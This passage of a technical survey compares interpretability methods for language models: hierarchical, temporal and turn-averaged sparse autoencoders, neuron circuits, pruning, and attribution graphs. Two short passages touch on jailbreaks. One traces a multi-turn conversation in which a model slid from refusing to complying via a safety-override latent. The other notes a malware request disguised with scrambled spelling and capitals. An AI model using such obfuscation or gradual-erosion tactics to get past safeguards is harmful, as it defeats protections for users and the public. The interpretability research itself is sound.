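where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of top-level latent $j$. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation into a space of few dimensions, where the small dictionary selects a single child, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The loss includes a separate term, with a weight of 0.1, for how well the top level reconstructs the activation alone. Without it, the top-level latents might do nothing except select children.

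A child can be active only if its parent is, so the program skips the children of inactive parents, and the second level adds very little running time. In the researchers' experiments, one top-level latent fired on marriage in several languages, and its children separated divorce, engagement and marriage itself. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical version reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE at every size they compared, with 16 or 64 children per parent.

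The structure is rigid, though. It has exactly two levels, allows one active child per parent, and puts each specific concept under a single parent. There is some evidence against the single-parent constraint. Bussmann and colleagues found that many of the narrower latents in their larger dictionaries matched several broader latents in the smaller ones, and they kept only the best match so that they could draw a tree.

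### Firing together is not enough

Researchers who want to find parents in an existing dictionary usually look at which latents fire together. If a latent for "dog" is active whenever a latent for "corgi" is, it looks like the parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this condition activation coverage. It requires that

$$\frac{\text{number of activations on which both parent and child fire}}{\text{number of activations on which the child fires}}>\tau ,$$

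for a chosen threshold $\tau$ near 1.

Some pairs of latents passed this test even though the two latents were unrelated. One supposed parent had no interpretable meaning, but it fired on about 20% of all tokens, often enough to cover many narrow latents. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". Two of its supposed children were specialised time latents, but a third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". That pair passed because the time latent was weakly active on those words and the test counts any activation above zero.

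Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the cases where the child fires, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true concept. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent, the score is

$$S(p,c)=\min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\;\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\big).$$

A high score means the parent and child both help rebuild the child's concept. The political latent scored much lower with the time latent than the two real children did.

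Their Tree SAE applies both conditions during training. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent does, which guarantees activation coverage. The loss measures how well the top level alone reconstructs the activation, then the top two levels together, and so on, which encourages parents and children to point in compatible directions. Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with more error left to explain.

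The main tests used dictionaries with 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. A much larger share of its parent-child pairs met both conditions. This comparison favours the Tree SAE, because Cao and colleagues designed both the loss and the measure around the same idea of what a parent is. They acknowledge that many of its latents never fire and that some of its pairs fail the second condition.

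The warning about activation coverage applies beyond the new design. An analyst who groups latents under a general label because they fire together may be describing a latent that fires on nearly everything. Checking directions as well as firing patterns takes little work and helps catch this error, but it doesn't show that the model uses the general feature.

### General over how many tokens?

All of these dictionaries describe one token at a time, but some general properties, such as topic or whether an answer is wrong, belong to a whole passage. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) try to find such properties by assuming that meaning changes slowly from token to token while grammar changes quickly.

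They reserve the first 20% of the latents for high-level features and ask them to reconstruct the activation alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A further term in the loss encourages these latents to be similar on neighbouring tokens and different on unrelated text. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of high-level latents at token $t$ of example $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of this term is

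$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} .$$

The denominator prevents the trivial solution in which the high-level latents are the same everywhere.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE's high-level latents were smoother than those of a Matryoshka SAE. Their average jump between tokens was 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the Matryoshka SAE. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance. Probes that used the temporal SAE were better at identifying a question's subject, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Steering with its high-level latents also changed the meaning of the model's text with less damage to coherence.

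A feature can change slowly and still be specific. A latent for Dallas might stay active throughout an article about the city, while a latent for plural nouns, which is very general, turns on and off. A single word such as "not" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. The 20% of latents that Bhalla and colleagues call high-level are therefore better described as persistent.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an ordinary SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. They point out that conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions, so it may be wrong to require smoothness between neighbouring tokens. Like Gaussian smoothing, averaging weakens what varies from token to token and keeps what the tokens share.

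In one of their examples, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for wrong answers to number puzzles, while the per-token SAE had latents for digits and arithmetic but none for the answer being wrong. The researchers chose this example for its clear contrast, so their larger comparison is more informative. Over 2,000 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of two lists of latents described each turn more completely. The turn-averaged list won 88% of its comparisons on average. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with the best per-token list, because averaging had removed the details that make a turn recognisable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarises this work, describes its contents as preliminary.

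Der and colleagues also tried to keep both levels in one dictionary. In their nested SAE, half of the 32,768 latents must reconstruct the turn's average, and the full set must reconstruct each token. This worked well in terms of reconstruction. The error was 0.167 on tokens, against 0.162 for a per-token SAE, and 0.116 on averages, against 0.097 for a turn-averaged SAE.

The nested SAE's descriptions were less convincing. The judge preferred its latents in only 32% of comparisons, and it was also worse than the turn-averaged SAE at identifying turns. About 99% of its strongest latents came from the half for averages, so it acted much like a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity. It came a close second on a measure that compares descriptions numerically, without a judge. On this evidence, combining two levels makes reconstruction only slightly worse, but it may make the strongest latents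 considerably worse at describing the text.

Circuits are much smaller when their nodes represent turns instead of tokens. With 128 active latents at each of four layers, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes at the turn level and 128,000 at the token level. In a 14-turn conversation where the model went from refusing to complying to repeating itself, the researchers traced the repetition by hand to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token SAE had no latent for such attempts, and its path went through chemical names and JSON, a data format. When the researchers changed individual latents to test the edges, the turn-level weights predicted the effects, but less accurately than the per-token weights.

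### Adjusting the number of active latents

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, vary a different setting. Their SAE uses more latents for complicated texts and fewer for simple ones. GPT-4.1-mini first rated passages from 0 to 10 for complexity, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the rating $c$ from the model's activation at the last token. The number of active latents is then

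$$k=k_{\min}+\frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+\exp\!\Big[-s\Big(\dfrac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}-\dfrac12\Big)\Big]},$$

where $s$ controls how sharply $k$ rises. A text in the middle of the range gets a number halfway between the minimum and the maximum. For Pythia-160m, $k$ ranged from 103 to 394.

Using a rating of each passage to set the number of active latents reconstructed activations better than SAEs with a fixed number. But it doesn't make the latents more general or more specific, since every text uses the same dictionary. A simple sentence might still be represented by 103 very narrow latents. The rating also applies to a whole passage, so an analyst can't use it to determine that layer 15 needs a longer description than layer 3.

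### How close is this to nested wavelet spaces?

A Matryoshka dictionary closely resembles the nested spaces of multiresolution analysis, but only in some respects. The first 6,144 latents can express anything the first 2,048 can, and dropping the later latents leaves a coarser description that still works. This nesting lets an analyst change resolution without switching to an unrelated dictionary.

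The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The first 2,048 decoder directions can span at most 2,048 of them, leaving at least 256 for later levels. The first 6,144 directions are enough to span the whole space, so the spaces may all be identical from the second level on, with nothing left for a further detail space to contain. Each level still enlarges the set of activations that the dictionary can describe with *few* latents. That set isn't a space in Mallat's sense, because the sum of two activations that each need 40 latents may need 80.

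The levels are not orthogonal either. A later latent in a Matryoshka dictionary may point partly in the same direction as an earlier one, so adding it also changes how much of the general feature the reconstruction contains, whereas adding the details in the Haar example never changed the averages. The levels also don't add up to the original activation. With 40 active latents, the reconstruction still missed 30% of the variance at the largest size.

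The split that Der and colleagues make between a turn's average and each token's remainder is closer to a true wavelet step. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $T$ activations $x_t$ in a turn, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{x}\cdot(x_t-\bar{x})=0 ,$$

so the two parts are perpendicular over the turn as a whole and add up exactly to the original. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each part. The exactness disappeared at that point, with an error on tokens of 0.212 against 0.162 for an ordinary per-token SAE with the same number of active latents. The separation also made circuits harder to trace. Ablating a turn-level latent shifts every token by the same amount, which leaves the remainders unchanged, so an analyst can't see any effect of the general latents on the specific ones.

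Wavelet levels also have a natural spacing, since each is twice as fine as the last. In Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary, each group of latents is about twice as large as the one before, but doubling the number of latents doesn't make their concepts half as broad. Choosing other sizes would move the boundary between coarse and fine. Two layers could therefore have dictionaries with identical nested sizes and still differ in how general their first 2,048 latents are.

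## Which units should a circuit be built from?

An analyst can build a circuit from a dictionary's features or from the model's own parts, such as whole blocks, attention heads or single neurons. The model's own parts leave nothing out, which no dictionary is guaranteed to do. But a block does so much that including it in a circuit doesn't explain a behaviour, and most researchers long considered neurons uninterpretable. Work since late 2025 has weakened the case against neurons, at least in MLP blocks.

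### From attention heads to latents

Early circuits in language models consisted mostly of attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name of the person who isn't the subject. Automated methods followed, including ACDC in 2023, which starts with every connection between heads and MLP blocks and removes those that hardly affect performance.

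These methods stayed coarse largely because finer units require much more computation. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which allow about 11,000 connections. Its 36,864 MLP neurons allow more than 600 million.

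In 2024, Marks and colleagues used SAE latents as nodes instead and called the results sparse feature circuits. Their method writes each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon .$$

Each latent in $\hat{x}$ is a possible node, and so is the whole remainder $\varepsilon$. The program runs the model on two prompts that need different answers, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and estimates how much each node contributes to the difference. If a latent has strength $v$ on the first prompt and $v'$ on the second, its score is

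$$\Delta v\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\,v'+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v},\qquad \Delta v=v-v',$$

where $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The circuit consists of the nodes whose scores pass a threshold.

The method averages the slope over many points because the slope at a single point can miss an effect. Suppose $v$ goes from 0 to 2, and $m$ rises by the same amount as $v$ until $v$ reaches 1, then stays flat. The slope at 2 is zero, so a score calculated there would also be zero. The average slope along the path is 0.5, and multiplying it by $\Delta v=2$ gives 1, the full change in $m$.

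Error nodes make the resolution of such a circuit uneven. A latent is a single number that ideally has one meaning, while an error node is an unlabeled vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Leaving the error nodes out drops everything the SAEs failed to reconstruct, but keeping them may leave an important step hidden inside a node that nobody can interpret.

The missing part can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Circuits need SAEs at several layers at once, which may worsen predictions further. The commenter leogao basically agreed but said that a dictionary should also be judged by whether people can state exactly when each latent fires.

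### Circuits of neurons

A circuit built from neurons needs no error nodes, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP block's output (apart from any constant offset). Arora and colleagues argue that the usual objection to such circuits, that they would be far too large, arose partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs used the coordinates of the block's output instead of the neurons' activations. The block computes these activations first, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output.

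Each neuron writes a fixed vector that is generally spread over all the output coordinates, so a circuit built from output coordinates may need thousands of nodes to represent what one neuron does. Neuron activations are more natural units because the model applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, while no such step singles out individual output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues compared the options on Marks and colleagues' benchmark for subject-verb agreement, which has four types of sentence. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs. For each type, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, kept those with the highest scores, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured faithfulness and a second quantity that they call completeness, which differs from Ameisen and colleagues' score of the same name. It asks how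 much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated and everything outside it, $\overline{C}$, is left alone:

$$\text{completeness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With Marks and colleagues' scoring method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. SAE circuits were somewhat smaller than the circuits of neuron activations.

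That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a scoring method called RelP. It treats the model as linear around the prompt by holding fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron's response. It scores every node in a single backward pass, whereas their version of the older method took ten.

RelP also corrects for double counting. A neuron's activation in Llama is a product of two numbers, say 2 and 3. Multiplying each number by its slope gives a score of $2\times3=6$ for the first and $3\times2=6$ for the second, so the scores add up to 12 even though the product is 6. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to 6.

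With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so the linear approximation affects only which neurons enter the circuit. Their additional tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope's SAEs, support the same conclusion, which is reassuring because a conversion step distorted Cho and colleagues' first count of latents in Llama Scope.

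Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, so these results may not carry over to harder ones. The 200 neurons also don't produce the behaviour alone, because the test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves every attention head running. A score of 1 is therefore easier to reach for a neuron circuit than for a circuit that also has to leave out most heads.

### Can people read the neurons?

A small circuit is not much use if people can't understand its parts. This was the original argument for dictionaries. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the network's most natural unit of computation, but not a natural unit for human understanding.

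Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, question that view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examine what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" on both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to two unrelated things if we look only at the inputs, but its effect on the output is the same both times. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

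Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another, so this does not show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The result may be enough for a circuit that explains a single prompt, but an analyst who wants to reuse a neuron's label on other prompts needs evidence that the label holds there too.

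The "John" neuron also complicates the idea of resolution. Its output is as specific as a single name, while its inputs range from computer security to the Bible. Whether it counts as a fine or a coarse part depends on which side the analyst describes. (The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tries neurons out on safety tasks.)

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Lawson and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on one layer fits later layers badly. Both findings can be true if directions keep their meaning while later layers add new ones that the old dictionary lacks. In that case, an analyst can compare neurons at different layers without first matching two dictionaries.

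Facts remain harder to divide into parts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Learned dictionaries are therefore still important. If 20 neurons together recall one fact, a single SAE latent for that fact would make the circuit much shorter, provided that the SAE's error doesn't contain part of the mechanism.

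### How many neurons does a model need?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes the broader working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Its main example is InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

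In the companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

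Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

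*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the most detailed objection to the sparsity claim. It applied a similar test to 23 open models, measuring how many of the most strongly active neurons must be kept on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table shows the results for the four families of models without experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
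|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share kept in Tigges and colleagues' model rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

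An explanation with 286,000 neurons is too large for anyone to read. That count is compatible with Arora and colleagues' results, because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact requires far more of the model than keeping its preference for "are" over "is". The count also doesn't show that dictionaries are better than neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has only 235 latents active per token, but it also leaves an error. A fair comparison would allow neurons and latents the same rise in loss.

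testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviours before anyone sees them in use. Neuron descriptions that work on sampled text provide only limited evidence about how a neuron will behave on unusual inputs.

The best unit may also depend on where in a layer the analyst looks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, an analyst could use neurons to describe what an MLP block computes and a dictionary to describe what the stream contains, within the same layer. This view would fit Arora and colleagues' results, but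 Linsefors presents it as a belief, and the neuron-circuit experiments don't test it directly.

### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

An analyst may not have to choose one size of part in advance. Haider and colleagues' method considers blocks, heads and neurons in a single search. It has six steps:

1. Give a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 to every attention block, MLP block, attention head and neuron. The neurons include the MLP block's output coordinates as well as its hidden units.
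2. Run the model on a normal prompt, such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", and on a corrupted one with 1901 in place of 1950.
3. Replace each part's activation with a mixture of the two: $h_i=m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}}+(1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$.
4. Adjust the masks to preserve the model's behaviour while switching off as many parts as possible.
5. Keep a part if the probability that its mask is above zero exceeds one half, and switch off the rest.
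6. If a block or head is off, switch off everything inside it.

The masks have to be random during training because a simple on/off switch has no useful slope. Each mask is drawn from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and training adjusts the distribution. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}})+\lambda\sum_i \Pr(m_i>0).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities diverge from the full model's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises a circuit that doesn't score the right answer higher by a set margin.

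The abstract describes separate sparsity penalties for each level, but this objective has only one $\lambda$ and gives every mask the same weight. An MLP block's own mask therefore has the same weight as the mask of one of its neurons. Switching off the block can still reduce the penalty more than switching off a neuron, because the 3,840 neuron masks inside the block then no longer affect the output and can fall to zero too. But an analyst can't adjust the penalty on blocks relative to neurons.

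The corrupted prompt determines what the circuit explains. Any part with the same activation on both prompts can be switched off without changing anything, so the sparsity term removes it. In the Dallas example, suppose the corrupted prompt named Oakland instead. The latents or neurons for "capital" would have similar activations on both prompts, so the search could drop them, even though the model needs them to answer with a capital city. The resulting circuit would explain why the model answers Austin rather than Sacramento, but not why it answers with a capital.

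Haider and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with three tasks: predicting an indirect object, a pronoun that matches a name, and a year later than one already given. The table compares their circuits with those from Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for connections. The neuron column counts only hidden units, and lower divergence is better.

| Task | Method | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | MLP neurons kept | Divergence | Accuracy |
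|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 100% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | Multi-granular | 34 | 6 | 26% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 40 | 12 | 100% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| | Multi-granular | 32 | 3 | 9% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Years | Edge Pruning | 36 | 12 | 100% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | Multi-granular | 9 | 6 | 9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The multi-granular circuits are much smaller and about as accurate, but on the first two tasks their output probabilities diverge three to five times as far from the model's. DiscoGP, another earlier method, behaved very differently from GPT-2 on indirect objects, with a divergence of 6.7, even though its accuracy was 93.1%. The size comparison is also somewhat unfair to Edge Pruning, which mainly removes connections and so may leave a block in place with few connections.

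The output coordinates were harder to prune than the hidden neurons on all three tasks. On the indirect-object task, the method removed 60% of the coordinates and 74% of the neurons. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that output coordinates make poor nodes.

### Does this give each layer its own resolution?

The method lets the number of parts vary from layer to layer, and nobody has to set that number separately for each layer. In the circuit for indirect objects, six layers have no MLP neurons, while the other six keep about 1,600 each on average.

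But the method uses its masks only to select which parts to include, and it always describes those parts at the finest level. If it keeps an MLP block, the circuit still includes each of that block's surviving neurons separately. A best-basis search could instead keep the block as one unit when listing its neurons added nothing useful.

The evidence for differences between tasks is also less clear than Haider and colleagues suggest. They write that most MLP blocks are essential for the task about indirect objects, while most can be removed for the task about years. But in their results, the method removes exactly half of the blocks for both tasks.

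### Searching through groups of nodes

A hierarchy could reduce the computation needed to search for a circuit. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) starts from an attribution graph and repeatedly merges strongly connected nodes into larger groups. It uses eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, much as Saito and colleagues do when they divide a graph for a best-basis search. A trained neural network then predicts which groups belong to the circuit. The search examines the members of those groups and removes any that ablation tests show aren't needed.

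The nodes are dictionary latents. Uddin and colleagues call the dictionary a cross-layer transcoder, but each layer's latents learn to reconstruct that same layer's activation. The dictionary is therefore closer to an SAE with an added part that predicts the next layer's latents.

Searching the hierarchy of a graph with $n$ nodes takes on the order of $n^2\log n$ steps by their theorem, compared with $2^n$ for trying every possible circuit. For 20 nodes, that is roughly 1,700 steps instead of a million. But exhaustive search is a weak baseline, because practical methods don't use it. A program that repeatedly tests every remaining node and removes the least important one needs at most $20+19+\dots+1=210$ tests. Attribution methods such as RelP score all the nodes in one backward pass.

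Uddin and colleagues' theorem also covers only the number of steps in their search, not the quality of the result. Coifman and Wickerhauser, by contrast, proved that their local comparisons find the lowest-cost basis in the whole tree when the cost function is additive. If Uddin and colleagues' search rejects a group because most of its members are irrelevant, it may lose the one member that matters. The step count also excludes the computation needed to find the eigenvectors and train the network that guides the search. That training requires circuits already known to be correct, which come from human annotation or from exhaustive search on small models.

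In their main experiments, Uddin and colleagues report that circuits preserved 82–97% of performance on algorithmic tasks, in models from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. This is evidence that the method can produce working circuits, although the lower figures are below the 90% that their protocol requires for a circuit to count as sufficient. The experiments don't measure how long the search takes. Supporting the claim about search time would require timing the whole procedure as the graph grows and comparing it with other practical methods at equal faithfulness. On small graphs, one could also check how often the method finds the same circuit as exhaustive search.

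### When do two circuits count as the same?

That last check requires a rule for deciding whether two circuits match, and the answer can depend on the size of the parts. Suppose two neurons in one MLP block, $a$ and $b$, both support the right answer, but either one is enough:

$$m=\min(1,\;a+b).$$

Both neurons have activation 1, and ablation sets them to 0. A circuit containing only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1, and so does one containing only $b$. These two circuits share no neurons, but they are identical at the level of blocks. Arora and colleagues' completeness measure would show that each is incomplete. Ablating $a$, for example, leaves $b$ to produce the full behaviour, which gives a completeness of 1 instead of 0. Only the circuit with both neurons is both faithful and complete.

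This is a small case of an identifiability problem, in which several explanations fit the data equally well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) consider such problems critical to understanding why interpretability findings can vary so much and generalise poorly. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a statistical error produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues note that SAEs, probes and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

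Coarse circuits tend to agree with one another, but the agreement may be uninformative. Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLP blocks in its circuits for indirect objects, pronouns and years. At the level of MLP blocks, the circuits are therefore identical and don't show how the three tasks differ. Neuron circuits can be more specific to a task, but they can also vary more between two prompts for the same task or between two runs of the same search.

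The overlap between two circuits should be compared with the overlap expected by chance at the same resolution. If two circuits each contain 6 of GPT-2's 12 MLP blocks, chosen at random, they will share 3 on average, or half of each circuit. If each instead contains 200 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons, also chosen at random, they will share about one on average. Sharing half of the blocks is therefore no better than chance, while sharing half of the neurons would be strong evidence of a common mechanism. For the same reason, the average structural similarity of 67% that Uddin and colleagues found between circuits in different model families is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated circuits would be.

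## How are traced features grouped into larger steps?

Two circuits that share few neurons may still match once an analyst groups the neurons into larger steps, such as "Dallas" or "say a capital". Researchers call these groups supernodes, and they made the ones in the Dallas diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku by hand.

### Building the graph

The usual starting point is circuit tracing, the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. It begins with training a cross-layer transcoder. At layer $\ell$, the encoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes the strengths of that layer's latents:

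$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\right).$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each latent then writes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error of those outputs plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

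where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants.

This penalty favors merging steps across layers. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about 1 to the penalty however much it writes. Suppose the expression in brackets is 2 for a latent that writes to one layer. Ten such latents, one per layer, add $10\times0.964=9.64$. A single latent that writes the same vectors to all ten layers has a norm $\sqrt{10}$ times as large but adds only 1.00.

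Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the largest transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. That isn't close enough for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error back as a fixed vector at each token and layer, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt.

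The local model's output then matches the original's exactly because it is constructed to, so an exact match on one prompt is no evidence that the two models would respond in the same way to an intervention. Similarly, the curve $y=x^2$ and its tangent at $x=3$ both give 9 at that point, but at $x=6$ the tangent gives 27 and the curve 36.

Freezing makes the effect of one latent on another linear. The edge from source $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ has weight

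$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t},$$

where $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$. The sum combines everything the source writes at the layers in between, so the edge doesn't show which of those layers mattered.

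Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the program takes absolute values and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3+\cdots = (I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

For example, if the output gets half of its input from one latent, and that latent gets 40% of its input from another, the second latent has an influence of 0.2 on the output along that path. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

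### Grouping by hand

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three latents excite the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one. The same grouping might make no sense on a prompt about digital cameras.

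Researchers generally want the features in a group to excite one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Depending on the claim they are making, they may also require the features to have similar contexts, similar effects on the output or similar edges. They tried clustering features by decoder direction and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

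Once the groups exist, the edge from group $S$ to group $T$ is a weighted average:

$$A(T,S)=\frac{\sum_{t\in T} e_t \sum_{s\in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} e_t}.$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $e_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group. Each member is weighted by $e_t$, so members that get most of their input from within the group count for less. Suppose $T$ has two members. One gets all of its input from outside $T$, including 60% from $S$, and the other gets half from outside, including 20% from $S$. The edge is then $(1\times0.6+0.5\times0.2)/1.5\approx0.47$, while a plain average would be 0.4.

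### What the graph leaves out

Some steps are missing before any grouping begins. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a latent that fires on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. The graph also shows only active latents, so it omits any latent whose suppression affected the output. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the inputs to the refusal latents.

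Transcoders may also be less accurate than the alternatives. Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons with SAEs conflict. In one, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three small models, while in another they did worse at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

Interventions on the original model can partly check a graph's accuracy. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. One layer after an intervention, changes in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

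### What merging across layers hides

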